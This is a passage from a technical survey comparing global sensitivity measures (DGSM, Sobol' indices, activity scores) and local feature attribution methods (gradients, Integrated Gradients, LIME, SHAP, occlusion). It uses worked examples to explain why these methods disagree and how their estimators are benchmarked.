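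A wave makes the disagreement larger. In $f = x_1 + 0.1\sin(20\pi x_2)$, $x_1$ contributes a variance of $\tfrac{1}{12}$ and $x_2$ contributes 0.005, so $x_1$ accounts for 94% of the total. The DGSM is 1 for $x_1$ and $(0.1 \times 20\pi)^2/2$, or about 19.7, for $x_2$. The bound on the total index of $x_2$ is 400 times the index itself. If the wave were ten times faster, the variances wouldn't change, but the DGSM of $x_2$ would be about 1,974.

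Which feature matters more in this model depends on the size of the change. Changing $x_1$ by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01, while the same change in $x_2$ can change it by up to 0.06. Changing $x_1$ by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1, but the same change in $x_2$ has no effect because the wave repeats every 0.1. On average, $x_2$ has the larger effect for changes smaller than about 0.08, and $x_1$ for larger ones. The DGSM reflects only the smallest changes, while the total index averages over random changes, most of which are larger than 0.08.

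The DGSM is easy to estimate in both models, but not in a model with a nearly vertical step. Let $f = r(x_1) + x_2$, where $r$ is 0 until $x_1 = \tfrac12$, rises linearly to 1 over a width of 0.0001, and stays at 1. The slope on this ramp is 10,000. Its square is 100 million over one ten-thousandth of the range, so the DGSM of $x_1$ is 10,000. The total index of $x_1$ is 0.75.

An analyst who computes exact slopes at 1,000 random points will miss the ramp with probability $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. The estimated DGSM is then zero, and the screening rule discards the feature that accounts for three quarters of the variance. The inequality holds for the exact DGSM, but not necessarily for an estimate. If a single point lands on the ramp, the estimate is 100,000, ten times too high. Getting the typical error down to 10% would take about a million points. The variance is much easier to estimate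 because about half the points fall on each side of the ramp.

The analyst can't detect the error from the sample, because 1,000 slopes of zero have no spread. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) describes the same problem in robotics, where researchers train controllers by averaging slopes through a physics simulator. Contact between objects makes the output nearly discontinuous, and the variance of the sampled slopes doesn't reflect the resulting error. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, propose testing for such regions and switching there to an estimator that needs no derivatives.

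### Activity scores

Several researchers have looked for measures that keep some advantages of slopes and agree better with the total index. Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, start from the observation that a model with many features may change mainly along a few directions. For example, $(x_1 + 2x_2)^2$ depends only on the combination $x_1 + 2x_2$. To find such directions, they compute the matrix

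$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f\, \nabla f^{\mathsf T}\big]$$

where $\nabla f$ is the list of slopes with respect to each feature. The DGSMs are the diagonal entries of $C$. Its eigenvectors $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the average squared slope along $w_j$. The directions with large eigenvalues span the active subspace. A direction is hard to interpret, however, so Constantine and Diaz convert the $m$ leading directions back into one number per feature, the activity score:

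$$\alpha_i(m) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_j\, w_{ij}^2$$

The activity score equals the DGSM when it includes all $d$ directions. With fewer, it leaves out the weaker directions, which can reduce a feature's score to zero. Constantine and Diaz give the example $f = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$, with both features uniform between −1 and 1. The features are interchangeable, and each has a DGSM of 1/3. But the eigenvalues are equal, so the choice of leading direction is arbitrary, and keeping only one direction can give scores of 1/3 and 0. They therefore advise using the score only where there is a clear gap between the eigenvalues.

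Constantine and Diaz report that the activity scores, total indices, DGSMs and two simpler measures give consistent rankings on a seven-feature model of a piston. The one exception in their values is that the total index and the DGSM rank the spring coefficient third and the piston's weight fourth, while the activity score with one direction reverses them. They present the agreement as evidence that the new activity score behaves like a standard measure, and say they don't aim to show it is superior.

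Yue and Ökten (2025), in *Global Activity Scores*, replace the slopes with average rates of change over longer steps, using a technique they had introduced in *The Global Active Subspace Method* (2023). With all directions included, the global activity score of $x_i$ is

$$\gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{f(x') - f(x)}{x_i' - x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

where $x'$ is the same point as $x$ except for a fresh random draw of $x_i$. The total index uses the same random jumps but doesn't divide by their length. The DGSM divides by the length but uses only infinitely short steps. So the new score lies between the two in its construction, and exact calculation for the three models shows that it often does in its results as well:

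| Model | Feature | Total index | DGSM | Global activity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | $x_1$ | 0.289 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Counterexample | $x_2$ | 0.289 | 3.26 | 1.58 |
| Counterexample | $x_3$ and $x_4$ | 0.237 | 1 | 1 |
| Wave | $x_1$ | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| Wave | $x_2$ | 0.06 | 19.7 | 1.85 |
| Ramp | $x_1$ | 0.75 | 10,000 | 19 |
| Ramp | $x_2$ | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The global activity score greatly reduces the extreme values, but it ranks the inputs in the same order as the DGSM in all three models. In the wave model, it still scores $x_2$ well above a feature that accounts for 94% of the variance, because dividing by the length of the jump gives short jumps a lot of weight. The score measures a third quantity, so an analyst who wants total indices can't simply substitute it.

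### A test with noise

Yue and Ökten tested the measures on a function of ten features, each uniform between −0.5 and 0.5:

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,x_i + 10\,(x_1x_2 - x_9x_{10}) + k\varepsilon$$

The last term is random noise, drawn afresh for each model run from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $k$. The values of $k$ tested are 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Without noise, the output has a standard deviation of about 5.8, so even the highest noise level is modest.

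The measures used similar numbers of model runs. The total indices, DGSMs and activity scores each took 220,000 runs, from 20,000 random points. The global activity scores took 202,000 runs, from only 2,000 points, because they need many more runs per point.

Apart from the noise, the function is linear in each feature, so the DGSM and the total index must give the same shares, and at $k = 0$ they did. At $k = 0.01$, the DGSM still ranked most features correctly but made them look much more alike, while the global activity scores with all ten directions had almost the same pattern as the total indices. At $k = 0.1$, the DGSM and the activity scores no longer identified the important features, while the global activity scores misplaced only features 1 and 6. At $k = 1$, the global activity scores deteriorated too, giving far too much weight to the least important features.

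The DGSM failed because Yue and Ökten approximated the slopes with steps of only $h = 0.001$. Each run has its own noise, so the difference between two runs contains two noise terms, and dividing by 0.001 multiplies both by 1,000. After squaring and averaging, the expected estimate is

$$\nu_i + \frac{2k^2}{h^2}$$

The exact DGSMs in this model range from 9 to 108. At $k = 0.01$, the noise adds 200 to each, which preserves their order on average but hides most of the differences. At $k = 0.1$, it adds 20,000. Each estimate then has a random error of about 200, even with 20,000 points, while the largest true difference between two features is 99, so the resulting order is close to random.

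The total index avoids this problem because its formula doesn't divide by a step. At $k = 0.1$, noise adds only 0.01 to the variance that the index assigns to each feature, and the smallest of those variances is 0.75. The global activity score does divide by a step, and if its steps were purely random, the very short ones would make the average effect of noise infinite. Yue and Ökten's estimator mostly avoids very short steps by placing the new values at fixed fractions of the range on either side of the old one. Some of the score's robustness therefore comes from the estimator rather than the score's definition.

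A longer step would have corrected the DGSM. This model is linear in each feature, so any step gives the exact slope when there is no noise, and a step of 0.5 would have reduced the amount noise added at $k = 0.1$ from 20,000 to 0.08. The choice is harder for a curved model, because a long step makes the slope estimate less accurate. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) develops a procedure for balancing this error against the error from noise, and *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) chooses the step from the noise level and the curvature. Yue and Ökten used 0.001 throughout. They also report that Morris's measure, the average absolute effect of a much larger step, was at least as robust on this function as their global activity score and gave a ranking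 consistent with the Sobol' indices. Noise is therefore a reason to avoid tiny steps, but not to prefer global activity scores over every older method.

### The total index as a yardstick

Yue and Ökten consistently judge a measure by how closely it agrees with the total indices. They include Sobol’ and Kucherenko's counterexample among their tests, and the DGSM does badly on it, as it does on the noisy function. But the DGSM's values in the counterexample are the exact average squared slopes, while its estimates on the noisy function are wrong even as average squared slopes. At the lowest noise level, a feature with an exact DGSM of 9 gets an expected estimate of 209. Comparing the DGSM with the total indices doesn't distinguish these cases, although only in the noisy one does it fail to compute what it is meant to.

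Their power-system test is harder to classify. It models the voltage at node 9 of the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network. The inputs are the power at each node, normally distributed with a standard deviation of half the mean. Node 4 has the second-largest total index, 0.22, but its normalised DGSM (its share of the sum of all the DGSMs) is at most 0.00003. The global activity scores put node 4 third and give the same top six nodes as the total index. The two methods again used similar numbers of runs, 141,000 for the global activity scores and 150,000 for the DGSM.

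Screening by the normalised DGSM, which divides each node's DGSM by the sum across nodes, would discard node 4. The inequality doesn't prevent this because it applies only to the DGSM before normalisation. For a normal feature, the DGSM times the feature's variance must be at least the total index times the output's variance. Node 4's exact DGSM, multiplied by the feature's variance, therefore can't be negligible compared with the output's variance. Its share of the sum can be tiny only if other nodes have very large DGSMs. Dividing by the sum also ignores how much each node's power varies, and the standard deviation at node 4 is about 14 times that at node 11. The very large values elsewhere could come from steep regions of the model or from errors in the estimated slopes. Repeating the calculation with several step sizes would help to tell these apart, because a real slope should stabilise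 as the step shrinks, while an error from noise should grow.

Agreement with the total index is a fair test for a method meant as a substitute that takes less computation. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), for example, builds on a measure of how unevenly the points are spread in a scatterplot of one feature against the output. Earlier work had found that such measures reproduce the ranking by total index well, but the paper acknowledges that there was no theory of what the substitute estimates or when its ranking can be trusted. Without one, agreement on test functions is almost the only evidence for the method, and it is weak evidence about a model unlike those functions.

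Using the total index as the yardstick also needs a reason. An engineer who worries about small measurement errors could use the DGSM instead, and the total index would then fail on the counterexample because it rates $x_1$ and $x_2$ as equal. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) discusses VARS, a rival approach based on how differences in the output grow with the distance between inputs. The paper defends Sobol' indices against claims that VARS is far more efficient, but accepts that which of the two is more intuitive depends on personal taste, discipline and the purpose of the model.

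## Why do feature attribution methods disagree about the same prediction?

The DGSM and the total index average over all inputs, but a feature's measured importance for a single prediction can also depend on whether the method uses small or large changes. Suppose a bank approves an applicant whose income is well above the level where the model stops rewarding it. A slightly lower income wouldn't change the output, so a method based on slopes gives income no importance. Having no income at all would change the output a lot, so a method that removes income gives it a great deal of importance. Local methods also differ in what they replace a removed feature with, and in how they divide an effect that two features produce together.

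### Five methods on one function

Take the function

$$f = \min(2x_1, 1) + 1.5\,x_2x_3$$

at the point (1, 1, 1), where the output is 2.5. The first term is saturated there: it rises until $x_1$ reaches ½ and then stays at 1. Most attribution methods also need a baseline, a reference value that stands in for an absent feature. Here the baseline is zero for every feature, which gives an output of 0.

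The *gradient* is the list of slopes at the point itself. The slope is 0 for $x_1$, because of the saturation, and 1.5 for each of the other two.

*Integrated Gradients* averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature travels:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

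Along this line, the slope in $x_1$ is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second, so $x_1$ gets 1. The slope in $x_2$ grows steadily from 0 to 1.5, so $x_2$ gets 0.75, and so does $x_3$. The three values add up to 2.5. Integrated Gradients values always add up to the difference between the output at the point and the output at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give a smooth example of saturation, $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The slope there is only 0.034, but Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 0.993, the whole change in the output.

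*Occlusion* replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the output falls. It gives 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to 4 because removing either $x_2$ or $x_3$ eliminates the whole product, so the product is counted twice.

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes copies of the input with random sets of features removed, runs the model on each copy and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and its coefficients are the attributions. With three features, there are eight possible copies. If all eight have equal weight, $x_1$ gets 1, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 0.75 each. If a copy's weight halves with every feature removed, all three features get exactly 1. If the weight falls faster than that, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each get more than $x_1$.

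*SHAP* uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players. It needs a value function $v(S)$, which gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The attribution is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. This is the same as revealing the features one at a time in random order and averaging how much the output changes when feature $i$ appears. If the baseline fills in for absent features, $x_1$ adds 1 in every order. $x_2$ adds 1.5 when $x_3$ is already known and nothing otherwise, so its average is 0.75.

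| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LIME, weight halves with each removal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Every number in the table is exact, yet Integrated Gradients and SHAP rank $x_1$ first, while the gradient and occlusion rank it last. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can also disagree with each other. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients assigns 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$, while SHAP assigns 1/2 to each.

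Most of these differences disappear when the model is linear. For $3x_1 + x_2$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP all return $3x_1$ and $x_2$. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this agreement to check its code, because three of its methods must rank the features identically when the model is a linear classifier. The gradient still differs from the other methods. At the point (0.1, 1), it gives 3 and 1, which ranks $x_1$ first, while the others give 0.3 and 1, which ranks $x_2$ first.

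### The measured disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought that the raw importance values from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down.

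The team then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that uses weighted regression), the gradient, the gradient times the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The four datasets covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger for the loan data, which has 20 features, and severe for the news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

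For photographs, agreement depended on which two methods were compared. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored whole segments of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and the gradient times the input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but these two pairs disagreed strongly with each other because they compute different quantities. The gradient and SmoothGrad are slopes, whereas the other two multiply a slope by the feature's distance from a baseline, as in the linear example above.

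Krishna and colleagues also found that disagreement was similar or stronger when the model was a neural network rather than logistic regression. They suggest that complex models are harder to explain, so different methods are more likely to give explanations that are false in different ways. But a more complex model also has more curves and interactions, which would make the methods disagree even if each computed its own quantity perfectly. The experiment favours this second reading, because sampling error can't account for much of the disagreement. The team computed exact Shapley values for the defendants, using all 128 possible groups of features, and increased the other methods' sample sizes until the results barely changed.

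Practitioners had no good way to resolve disagreements between methods. In a further study, 25 participants looked at pairs of explanations for the same defendant. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date, and how well an explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no method for resolving them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

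### What to explain, and how to share interactions

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes how feature attribution methods differ in three steps. In this framework, a method first fills in the absent features, which gives a version of the model for every possible set of known features. It then measures each version's output for one input, the variance of its output, or its prediction error. Finally, it turns these measurements into one number per feature, which requires a rule for dividing interaction effects among features.

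Measuring a feature's importance by its effect on the output's variance can give a different answer from measuring it by its effect on the model's error, for example when the model relies on a useless feature. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ as its prediction of $y$, where $x_1$ and $y$ are independent and both have mean 0 and variance 1. $x_1$ accounts for all of the output's variance. But the average squared error is 2 when the model uses $x_1$ and 1 when it always returns its mean of 0, so the importance of $x_1$ for accuracy is −1.

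Real rankings can differ in the same way. *MCIR* (2026) compares importance measures over ten runs on simulated house-energy data. Two measures based on prediction error had a rank correlation of 0.87 with each other, but each had a rank correlation of −0.38 with Shapley effects, which divide up the output's variance. *MCIR* attributes the gap to the measures' different targets and partly to approximation error in the Shapley effects, and says it does not treat agreement as a test of correctness.

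Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish pure, partial and full effects, which differ in how they count interactions. The pure effect of a feature is the change from revealing it when nothing else is known, so it includes no interactions. The full effect is the change from removing it when everything else is known, so it includes every interaction that involves the feature. The partial effect is the Shapley value, which splits each interaction equally among the features involved. In the three-feature function, $x_2$ has a pure effect of 0, a partial effect of 0.75 and a full effect of 1.5.

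A feature's effect can even change sign depending on which type of effect is measured. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a language model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" and explained its positive sentiment score. The word "but" had a negative pure effect because it slightly lowered the score on its own. Its partial and full effects were positive because it raised the score in combination with "bad" or "enjoyable".

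The same three choices also connect local attribution to the global measures:

| Method | What it explains | Absent features | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One prediction | Baseline | Full |
| SHAP | One prediction | Baseline, marginal or conditional | Partial |
| First-order Sobol' index | Output variance | Marginal | Pure |
| Total Sobol' index | Output variance | Marginal | Full |
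| Permutation importance | Prediction error | Marginal | Full |
| SAGE | Prediction error | Conditional in theory, marginal in practice | Partial |

Permutation importance is the rise in error after shuffling one feature, and SAGE applies the Shapley value to the error. The first-order and total Sobol' indices differ only in the last column. For example, in a model of California house prices, median income had almost no pure effect on the output's variance but a strong full effect, mainly because it interacted with latitude and longitude.

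### Filling in absent features

The marginal and conditional options in the table are two ways of filling in absent features from the data. A marginal value function draws the absent features without regard to the known ones, while a conditional value function draws them only from cases that match the known features. If the features are independent, the two are identical. If the model is also linear in each feature, both give the same result as a baseline set at the mean.

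With correlated features they can differ a lot, even for the model $f = x_1$. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and consider the point (1, 1). The expected output is:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the marginal value function, $x_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 1 and that of $x_2$ is 0. With the conditional value function, learning $x_2$ first raises the expected output to 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for $x_1$. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ a value of (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and $x_2$ a value of (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4.

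The marginal values describe which features the model uses. An engineer checking whether a faulty data feed for $x_2$ could affect the output needs these values, which show that it couldn't. The conditional values describe which features carry information about the output. They suit an analyst who has to guess the model's output from incomplete records, since $x_2$ is a good clue when $x_1$ is missing.

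Sarpong and Commey describe a long dispute about which version to prefer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost every use, because they think the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version in risk management, because the marginal one runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data. In the example, when $x_1 = 1$, $x_2$ is usually within 0.6 of 0.8 and is very rarely below −1, but marginal draws produce a value below −1 about 16% of the time. This does no harm when $f = x_1$, but a more flexible model might give strange outputs on such inputs. Some researchers also regard any credit for an unused feature as an error, which is a separate dispute.

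Correlation also changes the effect of the interaction rule. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a model that uses three features and ignores a fourth, with correlations of 0.9 between all four. With conditional filling-in, all four features, including the ignored one, had equally high pure effects but small full effects. Correlated features can similarly have high first-order and low total Sobol' indices.

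Using a baseline avoids the choice between distributions, but the attributions then depend on which baseline is chosen. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients gives ½ to each feature with the baseline (0, 0), but 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$ with the baseline (1, 0). The second baseline already has $x_1$ at its final value, so only $x_2$ can receive credit. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, accordingly counts differences between settings of a single method, as well as differences between methods, as disagreement.

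The framework doesn't explain all the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured. Of their six methods, only KernelSHAP fits it fully. Fumagalli and colleagues say it doesn't fully cover LIME, whose results also depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance. They describe the gradient times the input as a rough measure of influence, because it relies on a linear approximation at one point.

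Disagreement can also come from the model. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ make identical predictions, but marginal SHAP credits only $x_1$ in $f$ and only $x_2$ in $g$. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports this kind of disagreement between different types of models, such as tree-based and linear ones, that made the same predictions about criminal defendants. The disagreement was smaller with LIME than with SHAP. Switching to another attribution method wouldn't necessarily remove the disagreement, because the models compute their predictions differently.

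### Sobol' maps and gradient maps of images

The contrast between variance and slopes also appears in explanations of image classifiers. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) divided each image into an 11 × 11 grid. They made 3,936 masked copies of the image, fading each region towards a baseline, such as black, by a random amount. They then ran the classifier on these copies and estimated each region's total Sobol' index. Sobol' indices usually describe a model globally, but here all the variance comes from masking one image, so the map explains one prediction.

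A gradient map instead colours each pixel by its slope. Fel and colleagues object that it covers only an infinitely small neighbourhood of the image, and that the slopes often vanish when the classifier's score is close to its maximum. This can change a ranking, as it does for the three-feature function. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the brightness of three regions, and each mask fades them independently to a random level between 0 and 1, the total indices are 0.49, 0.29 and 0.29. The Sobol' map therefore ranks $x_1$ first, while the gradient map gives it zero.

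A gradient map is more local than the DGSM because it uses the slope at a single point. Averaging the squared slopes over the same masks gives 2, 0.75 and 0.75, which also puts $x_1$ first, so the choice between slopes and variance doesn't affect the order. The two maps disagree in this case because one uses a single point and the other uses a range of inputs.

Sobol' maps can also find regions that occlusion misses. Suppose a classifier recognises a cat from either eye, so that its score is $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Covering one eye changes nothing while the other is visible, so occlusion gives both eyes zero. With random masks, each eye has a total Sobol' index of 0.6. Occlusion includes the interaction between the eyes, but that interaction is negative and exactly cancels each eye's own effect. Sobol' indices square these terms, which prevents the cancellation but also removes the direction of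 the effect. Fel and colleagues therefore also tried a version that takes the sign from occlusion.

The global measures disagree about images as well. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study* (Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) applied Morris's method, Sobol' indices, the DGSM and three other measures to a network that reads handwritten digits. The measures ranked the pixels somewhat differently, and the DGSM gave especially inconsistent results. Sadeghi and Matwin chose the sample settings by a search that balanced performance against the number of samples. The settings ranged from 50 for Morris's method to 1,000 for the DGSM, so sampling error may account for some of the difference.

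### A test for real disagreement

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement reveals something about the model only if the two methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. They propose a short protocol for checking this. An analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. One method might explain a probability while the other explains its log-odds, or one might score pixels while the other scores segments. The analyst then compares the value functions and baselines, and measures each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. The analyst should report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches.

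The protocol would rule out many reported disagreements. For instance, the gradient and KernelSHAP fail the value function check because the gradient doesn't have a value function. The protocol would also identify a more worrying case, in which the same method with the same settings ranks the features differently each time it runs. This is an estimation error that a larger sample may fix.

But the protocol has no step for checking how each method divides interactions among features. In the three-feature function, occlusion and SHAP explain the same output, use the same baseline and have no approximation error. They still rank $x_1$ differently, because occlusion credits the full interaction to both $x_2$ and $x_3$, while SHAP splits it between them. An analyst who followed the protocol could therefore mistake another difference in target quantity for a substantive disagreement. Adding Fumagalli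 and colleagues' distinction between pure, partial and full effects as a further step would fix this.

### Regions where methods agree

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) try to reduce disagreement by explaining the model separately in different regions of the input space. They use Fumagalli and colleagues' framework and hold fixed what the methods explain, so the remaining differences come from interactions or from how the methods fill in absent features.

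One example is $f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, $x_1$ is standard normal, and $x_4$ is normal with mean $x_3$ and variance 1. Over all inputs, the pure effect of $x_1$ is zero because the positive and negative values of $x_2$ cancel, but its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. Among inputs where $x_2 = 1$, both effects are $3x_1$. The marginal pure effect of $x_4$ is $2x_4$, but the conditional one has an extra term because $x_4$ gives information about $x_3$. Splitting the data by $x_3$ removes this term.

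GRANITE finds such regions with a decision tree. At each step, it tries multiple splits on every feature and keeps the one that most reduces the average difference between two chosen explanations. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on a gradient-boosted model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from ten features. One split left 30% of the original disagreement between pure and full local effects, and three levels of splits, which allow up to eight regions, left 4%. For marginal and conditional local effects, one split left 36% of the disagreement and three levels left 11%. These results come from test data the algorithm hadn't used to choose the regions.

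The regions can be informative in themselves. The split between working days and other days was important because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, and averaging over all days blurs the two patterns.

Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when effects change abruptly. For $x_1x_2$ with two independent, uniformly distributed features, halving the range of $x_1$ reduces the average squared difference between pure and full effects to a quarter, but no finite number of splits eliminates the difference. Using many small regions would bring the methods' results closer together but make the explanation harder to read.

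Splitting the data into regions also changes what the attributions mean. In a region where $x_2$ is always 1, a method that fills in absent features from the region's own data gives $x_2$ zero attribution, even though changing it to −1 would reverse the effect of $x_1$. With such a method, the influence of $x_2$ appears only in the boundaries between regions. A method with a fixed baseline from outside the region, such as $x_2 = -1$, can still give $x_2$ a nonzero attribution. In the bicycle model, a regional explanation compares a Monday morning with other working hours in the same region rather than with all hours of the year.

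## Can a method be wrong, or worse than another, about its own question?

Attribution methods often give different results because they compute different quantities, but some are still better than others. Some methods estimate the same quantity, so researchers can rank them by their error for a given number of model runs. A method can also compute its quantity perfectly and still be the wrong choice for the conclusion its user wants to draw. Researchers disagree about whether to blame the method or the user for that.

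### Eight estimators of one index

Sensitivity analysts have proposed many formulas for estimating total Sobol' indices from a sample of model runs. Jansen's formula, from 1999, takes half the average squared change in the output when $x_i$ gets a fresh random value, and divides it by the estimated variance of the output. In 2008, Saltelli and colleagues published a formula that multiplies outputs instead of subtracting them:

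$$\hat T_i = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v=1}^{N} f(b_v)\,f(b_v') - \hat f_0^{\,2}}{\hat V(Y)}$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are random points, and $b_v'$ is the same as $b_v$ except for a fresh draw of $x_i$. The mean $\hat f_0$ and the variance come from a separate sample. Both formulas approach the true index as the sample grows, but their errors in small samples are very different. Suppose $x_i$ has no effect, and the output has mean 10 and variance 1. Jansen's formula returns exactly 0, because every difference is 0. With 100 points, a sample mean is typically off by about 0.1. If the output averages 10 in the separate sample and 10.1 at the points in the sum, with a variance of 1 in both, the 2008 formula returns $1 - (10.1^2 + 1 - 10^2) = -2.01$. If the two averages are swapped, it returns 2.01. Both values are impossible, since a total index lies between 0 and 1.

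Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, compared these two formulas with six others. Most earlier comparisons had used a few standard test functions and varied little besides the number of runs, so an estimator might have won because of the setup. Puy and colleagues therefore drew the conditions of each test at random. Across 18,432 simulations, they varied the number of features from 3 to 100, the number of model runs from about 10 to 1,000, the sampling method and the feature distributions. In each simulation, all eight estimators had roughly the same number of runs.

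The test functions were random too. The study used an extended version of a program developed by William Becker, one of the team. It gives each feature one of ten shapes, such as a line, a wave, a sudden jump or no effect. The program multiplies the shapes of randomly chosen pairs and triples of features to create interactions, gives each term a random weight and adds the terms up. Most of the weights are small and a few are large, so about a fifth of the features have most of the influence, as is common in real models.

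Four estimators recovered the order of the features well, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between the estimated and true rankings. They were Jansen's, Razavi and Gupta's, Azzini and Rosati's, and one published by both Janon and colleagues and Monod and colleagues. Three others, including the 2008 formula, had medians of about 0.35, and the last had a median of about 0.2. These four less accurate estimators sometimes reversed the true order. Puy and colleagues attribute the reversals to impossible values like those in the example above, and note that Saltelli and colleagues later corrected the mismatch between the two samples.

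### How far that ranking holds

The comparison also depends on how one measures error. Suppose the true indices of three features are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. An estimator that returns 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 ranks the features correctly but has an average error of 0.3. Another that returns 0.35, 0.4 and 0.1 ranks them incorrectly but has an average error of about 0.08. An analyst choosing which feature to measure should prefer the first estimator, and one who needs the sizes of the indices should prefer the second.

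Razavi and Gupta's estimator was among the best at ranking features, but in several simulations its average error was above 100, for an index that can't exceed 1. Puy and colleagues suggest that it overestimates all the indices without changing their order. The estimator compares outputs at points a fixed distance apart, 0.2 in this study. A distance of 0.01 would reduce the bias, but for ten features it would raise the number of model runs per starting point from 41 to 991.

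The other three leading estimators did well on both measures, which is strong evidence for preferring them to the 2008 formula, but the evidence for ranking those three against each other is much weaker. Becker had earlier found Jansen's estimator better at ranking features than Janon and Monod's, but the larger study found no significant difference. Puy and colleagues had no exact values to test against, because the random functions were too varied to solve by hand. They used Jansen's formula with a much larger sample as the "truth", which might slightly favour Jansen's estimator but could hardly explain a gap between 0.9 and 0.35.

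They then calculated Sobol' indices for the benchmark itself, treating each estimator's score as the output and the test conditions as the features. The choice between scoring the whole ranking and scoring mainly the top places accounted for 20% to 30% of the variance in ranking performance. For the three estimators that did well on both measures, the form of the test function and the distributions of its features accounted for about another 20%. Much of the remaining variance came from interactions between conditions, which a benchmark that changes one condition at a time would miss. For example, nearly all the estimators ranked features reasonably well when there were at most ten, and large differences appeared only with more.

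### Estimators of Shapley values

An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every group of known features, which is about a billion groups for 30 features. Estimators use a sample of the groups instead. Sarpong and Commey point out that the methods in this family also differ in their value functions, so a fair test of the estimators has to keep the value function fixed.

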